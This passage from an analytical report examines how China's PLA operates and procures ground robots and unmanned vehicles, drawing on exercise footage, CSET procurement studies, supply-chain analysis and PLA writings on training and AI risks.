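In some of the 17 unclear cases, the machines may have driven themselves between waypoints or followed a soldier without anyone mentioning it. Remote driving is easy to recognise on film because the operator has goggles or a controller, but a vehicle that drives itself looks exactly like one whose operator is out of sight. The method of sorting is therefore biased towards remote driving.

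Chinese state media and companies like to advertise autonomy, however, as the captions at Zhuhai show. If a brigade had sent an armed vehicle across open country without anyone steering it, its publicity officers would have had a good reason to say so on camera. Secrecy might have stopped them, although they did show the weapons. The most likely reading is that PLA units mostly steer their ground robots by hand, with some automatic help that nobody has described in public. The evidence for this is fairly good for armed vehicles but weak for carriers and robot dogs.

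The dates in the table are those of the exercise or, where that is unknown, of the report.

| How the machine moved | Number of cases | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | 6 | GJ-2 desert exercise (August 2023); 83rd Group Army's rocket vehicles (August 2025); ZRY222 (January 2026); Type 529 minesweeping boat (June 2026); Corporal Wu's carrier (July 2026); 78th Group Army's robot dogs (November 2026) |
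| Scripted movement | 1 | Navy drones over mudflats (October 2026) |
| Demonstrated self-driving | 0 | None |
| Unclear | 17 | Tanks and robots on the Qinghai-Tibet plateau (August 2019); GJ-2 with J-16s (August 2023); GJ-2 with J-16s (December 2023); Golden Dragon with Cambodia (2024); logistics competition (August 2024); Xinjiang resupply (January 2025); robot wolves with infantry (July 2025); GJ-11 with J-20 (November 2025); 79th Group Army's robot dogs (January 2026); 11th Minesweeping Squadron (March 2026); urban assault drill (April 2026); 82nd Group Army's mine-clearing trials (April 2026); J-20 brigade's teaming methods (June 2026); robot dogs and small drones (August 2026); China-Laos medical exercise (September 2026); counter-terrorism team (September 2026); 76th Group Army in the Gobi (October 2026) |

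## What the PLA is buying and whether its soldiers can use it

If PLA units mostly steer their ground robots by hand, their purchases may show whether they plan to continue. A purchase usually starts when a military office publishes a request with specifications and a deadline. Companies and universities bid, and a later notice gives the winner and often the price. The supplier builds or adapts the machine, and a unit tests it. After delivery, someone has to write operating rules and train the soldiers who will drive it.

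No public record covers a single Chinese ground robot through all of these stages, so the evidence for each stage comes from different machines. Outsiders can see the early stages best because the PLA has to describe what it wants to get bids from unfamiliar firms. Much of what outsiders know about the later stages comes from PLA Daily.

### Contracts and requests

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) produced the two main studies of these documents. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 award notices for AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They counted 1,560 winners and researched the 338 that had won at least two contracts. They defined "AI-related" broadly, including logistics systems and virtual reality as well as autonomous vehicles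 and language models.

The sums are small. The 2,090 notices with a price total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 per contract. That could pay for software, a study or a few prototypes, but not for a fleet of armoured robots. The number of notices rose from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues call this a 16 percent increase, but by their own counts it is about 20 percent.

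Norinco was among the three state-owned companies with the most contracts. The study gives no total for ground robots, but it names several contracts that bear on unmanned vehicles or on the people who operate them:

| Contract | Winner | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Software that models the surroundings of unmanned platforms for navigation, with materials for modifying the platform | East China Normal University | Not stated |
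| Proof-of-concept hardware for swarms that navigate together | Beijing University of Technology | Not stated |
| Decision and control system that combines people and machines | Northwestern Polytechnical University | About $167,000 |
| Simulator for controlling a medium-range drone | A research institute of the state electronics group CETC | Not stated |
| Virtual training system for drones | PIESAT, a listed aerospace software company | $222,111 |

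East China Normal University's contract is the most closely related to driving across country. Its title refers to "semantic" modelling, which generally means software that labels the objects around a vehicle, so that it can tell a gate from a wall. But the title also mentions an "unmanned platform", which could be a land vehicle, a boat or an aircraft.

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied requests for proposals, which come before contract awards. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years and read a large part of them by hand. They concentrated on command, communications, surveillance and targeting, and left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to a later paper, but they included robots used for surveillance, such as robot dogs.

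The study is more useful on command software. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once, at distances of over 200 miles. Others were for radio networks to link individual soldiers with vehicles, or to pass data within swarms of different kinds of unmanned machines. A mixed group on land needs much the same things. These requests are fairly good evidence that the PLA wants to get beyond one operator steering one robot, and that it did not yet have software it was satisfied with.

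In their article on China's military AI, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul write that the PLA is prototyping AI to pilot unmanned combat vehicles. This is the most direct sign in the procurement record that the PLA wants fighting vehicles to drive themselves. The article doesn't specify whether the vehicles travel on land or how well the prototypes work.

The PLA's interest in autonomous vehicles dates back to at least 2020. An earlier CSET study of contracts from April to November of that year found that about 1.9 percent concerned AI or autonomy, and it listed navigation for autonomous vehicles among the main purposes. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the study counted about 120 contracts for autonomous vehicles, against just over 60 for intelligence and reconnaissance. Many of the 120 probably concerned aircraft, since the researchers stressed drone swarms. Despite six years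 of buying, there is still no public case of a PLA unit using a ground robot that chose its own path.

### What the public documents leave out

The 2,857 awards and 9,000 requests are not a reliable guide to the share of projects that went ahead. The requests include early announcements of an intention to buy as well as formal tenders, so one purchase can appear more than once. The award data also has a gap in the first four months of 2023.

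Both collections exclude classified documents, and Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems, so an armed vehicle like Norinco's VU-T10 would probably not appear. McFaul and colleagues also note that a firm that does well on a public contract may then get non-public ones. Promising projects could therefore disappear from the public record as they begin to succeed, which would make the programme look more experimental than it is.

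The requests also can't show whether anyone delivered a working product. Outsiders can't easily check them, because the documents are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues left out citations to individual requests, though they invite readers to ask for those citations.

Deadlines are more informative, because many requests allow only three to six months. That is enough time to adapt an existing robot or write software, but hardly enough to design a new armoured vehicle. Probasco and colleagues read the short deadlines and small budgets as a sign that the PLA is trying many things and expects some to fail.

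Analysts disagree about whether the PLA is trying the right things. ISW warns that the PLA may be preparing for a technologically advanced form of unmanned warfare that fits poorly with today's wars, in which both sides use up large numbers of cheap machines. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul found requests for large quantities of small, cheap drones, which weakens ISW's criticism where aircraft are concerned. The criticism may still hold on the ground, where one company relied on a carrier that a corporal had built himself.

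### Humanoids for research

The humanoid robot purchases that Baptista describes in his September 2026 report look like research and seem far from putting a weapon into service. He reviewed more than 100 procurement notices, academic studies, patents, company materials and official publications, and found no evidence that China had deployed an armed humanoid with an operational PLA unit. Public documents would not necessarily reveal a secret trial.

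In May 2025 the PLA invited bids for one humanoid robot, with installation and training included. Four months later, a notice with a contact address at the National University of Defense Technology was for a system to help a humanoid perceive and handle objects. Reuters could not establish whether anyone filled either order. In June 2026 the PLA budgeted about $300,000 for equipment to collect and label camera, radar and motion data for humanoids, including data on the terrain they could cross. Because the PLA still needs to gather this kind of data, it is some way from sending a humanoid into a building under fire.

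The PLA's publicity is well ahead of this. In December 2025 its Eastern Theater Command released a montage of AI-generated images in which humanoid and four-legged robots overwhelm Taiwan's defences. In July 2025, PLA Daily had discussed how a robot might be authorised to fire on a living target after a person had verified the target.

Norinco's own humanoid, Fuxi, has more modest duties, which the company's August 2026 materials list as sentry duty, patrols and reconnaissance. The robot can work with a remote-control system, which avoids the hardest problem of getting it to make every decision itself. Norinco has also used remote control for its armed ground vehicles.

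### Civilian machines and foreign parts

Of the 338 repeat winners in the CSET award study, 243 were companies that report no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions, but their average contract was worth less than a quarter as much as a state-owned company's. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that some of these firms almost certainly have indirect ties to the state.

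Troops also receive civilian machines that have had little military development. In July 2023 Chinese television showed the 83rd Group Army dropping ammunition to soldiers from a drone with an improvised box underneath. Janes (2023) identified the drone as a crop-spraying model sold on a Chinese shopping site. Two years later, soldiers from the same group army used goggles and hand controllers, which hobby drone pilots also use, to drive rocket-carrying ground vehicles.

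The Chinese company Unitree sells a robot dog called the Go2 on the civilian market. *China's War Wolves* (Singleton, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) reports that versions with rifles have appeared in PLA exercises and that military institutions have sought robot-dog services through firms including Unitree. The memo's publisher, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), is a Washington think tank that wants the United States to constrain China's robotics programmes and the ties between its civilian and defence industries, so it has a motive to present those ties as close. The exercises are good evidence that soldiers have the robots, but weaker evidence that Unitree set out to put weapons on them.

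In October 2022 Unitree joined Boston Dynamics and other robot makers in an open letter pledging not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. The pledge does little to stop customers from mounting rifles on them, which can be done without the maker's knowledge. Landship, which supplied self-driving software for Norinco's P60, openly promotes military uses of its work.

The sensors may be civilian too. Singleton and colleagues studied pictures of the September 2025 parade and saw what appear to be lidars. One closely resembles a model from Hesai, a Chinese supplier to carmakers, though the team could not confirm who made it. If they are lidars, they suggest that the designers want the vehicle to do at least some driving by itself, because a remote driver mainly needs cameras. But they could also just warn the operator of obstacles.

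Chinese companies account for nearly 80 percent of global lidar sales, so a foreign embargo on lidars would hardly slow the PLA. The PLA is more vulnerable on chips. Probasco and colleagues found requests for advanced processors from the American companies Nvidia and AMD, and for language models trained on American hardware. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (Emerging Technology Observatory, 2026), by researchers at CSET, uses such documents to argue for restricting that access. But training a large model takes far more computing power than running driving software in one vehicle, and Landship planned to use a Huawei computer on board.

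Robots with legs and hands also need mechanical parts that Chinese firms have struggled to make. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Cheung (2025), of the Jamestown Foundation, described several of them:

- **Harmonic drives.** These compact gears let a joint move smoothly and precisely. One Japanese company held about 80 percent of the international market, although a Chinese rival had reached roughly 26 percent of sales in China.
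- **Planetary roller screws.** They turn a motor's rotation into a straight push, for example in a robot's thigh. Japanese and European makers had about 90 percent of the Chinese market in 2022.
- **Six-axis force sensors.** They measure how hard a hand or foot is pressing and in which direction. An American company led the market.

China's factories have been catching up, so the shares may well be out of date. An embargo would hurt humanoids much more than the vehicles that the PLA actually uses with its infantry. A tracked carrier, for example, has no limb joints and doesn't need most of these parts.

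Software may move from civilian to military vehicles more easily than hardware does. Wang and colleagues found few PLA-affiliated articles on self-driving transport, but they expect progress to come from China's large commercial market, whose software could be used in military trucks. That is plausible for a supply column on a road, but the same software would be poorly prepared for ditches and tall grass, because car makers have no reason to train it to handle them.

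### From the warehouse to the training ground

According to Takshashila, the deputy brigade commander who refused to make the mine-clearing trials easier was reacting against older habits. It reads PLA Daily's account as an implicit admission that the PLA had probably fielded equipment below combat standard, so some of it sat in warehouses or failed when needed. This is an inference from one article, but a later article in the same newspaper is consistent with it.

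In May 2026 PLA Daily warned that some units had little trust in their new systems and that people and machines coordinated poorly. The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China's rapid weapon development?* (2026) quotes the newspaper's complaint that some units treated new equipment as "treasured assets" and locked it away, while others had not studied how it worked or trained enough specialists. PLA Daily said personnel without technical expertise could not operate unmanned systems effectively, let alone coordinate them with crewed ones. It told commanders to use the equipment boldly.

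The newspaper did not name the units or estimate how many had the problem, but PLA Daily seldom publishes this kind of criticism of current practice. Officers have a reason to leave expensive robots in storage, because they would have to explain wrecking one in training but may never have to explain not using it.

The risk is greater when units lack instructions. The Strategy Bridge's *The Human Factor in the “Unmanned” Systems of the People's Liberation Army* (2017), by the American analyst Elsa Kania, describes how drone units coped without them. In the mid-2000s, instruction often depended on a single person's experience. Major Li Changyong took command of a drone battalion in 2012 and wrote lengthy operating regulations for its aircraft, with help from manufacturers and technicians. Kania found similar accounts from units in two other group armies. One sergeant had taught an estimated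 80 percent of the PLA's drone specialists.

The PLA had drafted its first training outline for drones more than a decade earlier, in 2001. Such outlines set the goals and content of training, and the PLA often needs several years to write or revise one. A supplier with a six-month deadline can change the software many times in that period. Units therefore probably have to write some manuals themselves, and a good one is useful. But these manuals cause problems when two units write different rules for the same vehicle and then have to fight together, or when a manual's author leaves.

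The PLA has since made drone training more formal. Liu, writing in the South China Morning Post, reported that the first professional drone operators had taken a certificate exam at the Army Engineering University. *Lift-off*, a later article in the same newspaper, reported that the PLA ground force was introducing formal qualifications after two years of trials, with tests of both theory and practice. The simulators in the CSET award data are consistent with this greater attention to training, since they let beginners crash without damaging equipment.

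There is less evidence from 2025 and 2026 that the PLA is fixing these problems. In June 2025 it announced an engineering university for its Information Support Force, the branch that runs military networks. Wang and colleagues report that the university offers ten majors, including intelligent vision and big data, and will train technical officers. But it is an existing college of the National University of Defense Technology with a new name and a higher rank, so the number of places may not have grown much. Its graduates would also be more useful for keeping networks running than for driving robots in the field.

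Training within units is more practical. In April 2025 Chinese television showed members of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, assembling and modifying their own small attack drones. A Chinese military commentator quoted in Global Times' *Chinese People’s Armed Police train with FPV drones* said that flying them took exceptional skill and extensive training. Soldiers who have built a drone can usually repair it, which helps them trust it. But building drones this way does little for standardisation, because each workshop may produce a slightly different one.

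The PLA seems to have no public equivalent of the drone qualification for ground robots, and no published regulation or specialist post for them from 2025 or 2026, though it may have internal ones. If it doesn't, a drone certificate is a poor substitute, because drone pilots never have to judge from a camera picture whether a slope will tip the machine over. Even practised drivers went no faster than walking pace in the hillside test near Beijing.

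### The obstacles that PLA writers see

Better training would solve only part of the problem. Wang and colleagues sorted the worries in PLA-affiliated journals and newspapers from January 2024 to July 2025 into three groups: scarce data, users who understand too little about AI, and new weaknesses for an enemy to exploit.

Data is scarce because the PLA has little recent combat experience and has not combined its existing data well. PLA researchers suggest recording more exercises, using the same measurements across different systems, and filling gaps with simulated data. Simulation can easily generate many muddy fields, but a vehicle trained on them learns only what the programmer knew about mud. Field exercises are slower but more valuable. When a self-driving vehicle is kept locked in a warehouse, its crew gets no practice and its developers get no recordings.

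The second worry is more about judgement than technical skill. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argues that because an AI model can't take responsibility for what it does, its users have to ask it the right questions, know its limits and settle in advance who is accountable. Other writers want a standard set of AI courses and a library of worked cases. The appearance of these proposals in journals suggests that many officers have had no such training.

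One fear is that AI creates new weaknesses. An enemy might hide a backdoor in the software, feed it false signals or maps, or attack the computing centres and power stations it depends on. AI can also go wrong without enemy interference. PLA authors describe "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only the options the software has picked out. They also worry about mistakes so unlike human ones that nobody thinks to look for them. For example, an operator might check whether a vehicle has mistaken a bush for a soldier, but not whether a pattern of shadows has made it ignore a wall.

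This makes the complaint about low trust harder to answer. PLA Daily urges soldiers to use the machines more boldly, while the researchers warn that soldiers may trust them too readily. Both can be right, even about the same soldier, who might leave a robot unused for a year and then accept every label on its screen. Telling troops to be bold addresses only the underuse, and they also need enough hours with the machine to have seen it fail.

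Wang and colleagues reviewed journals and newspapers and found many reports of PLA units already using AI in warehouses and supply management, but only concepts for machines that work together in combat. These publications are imperfect evidence of what units do, but the contrast is believable because a warehouse has flat floors, known routes and no jamming.

One proposal in the literature would lend soldiers to large civilian construction projects that use AI, so that they gain practical experience working beside such machines. They would learn how often the equipment stops and what it takes to restart it, but they would have to learn elsewhere how it behaves when someone is trying to deceive it.
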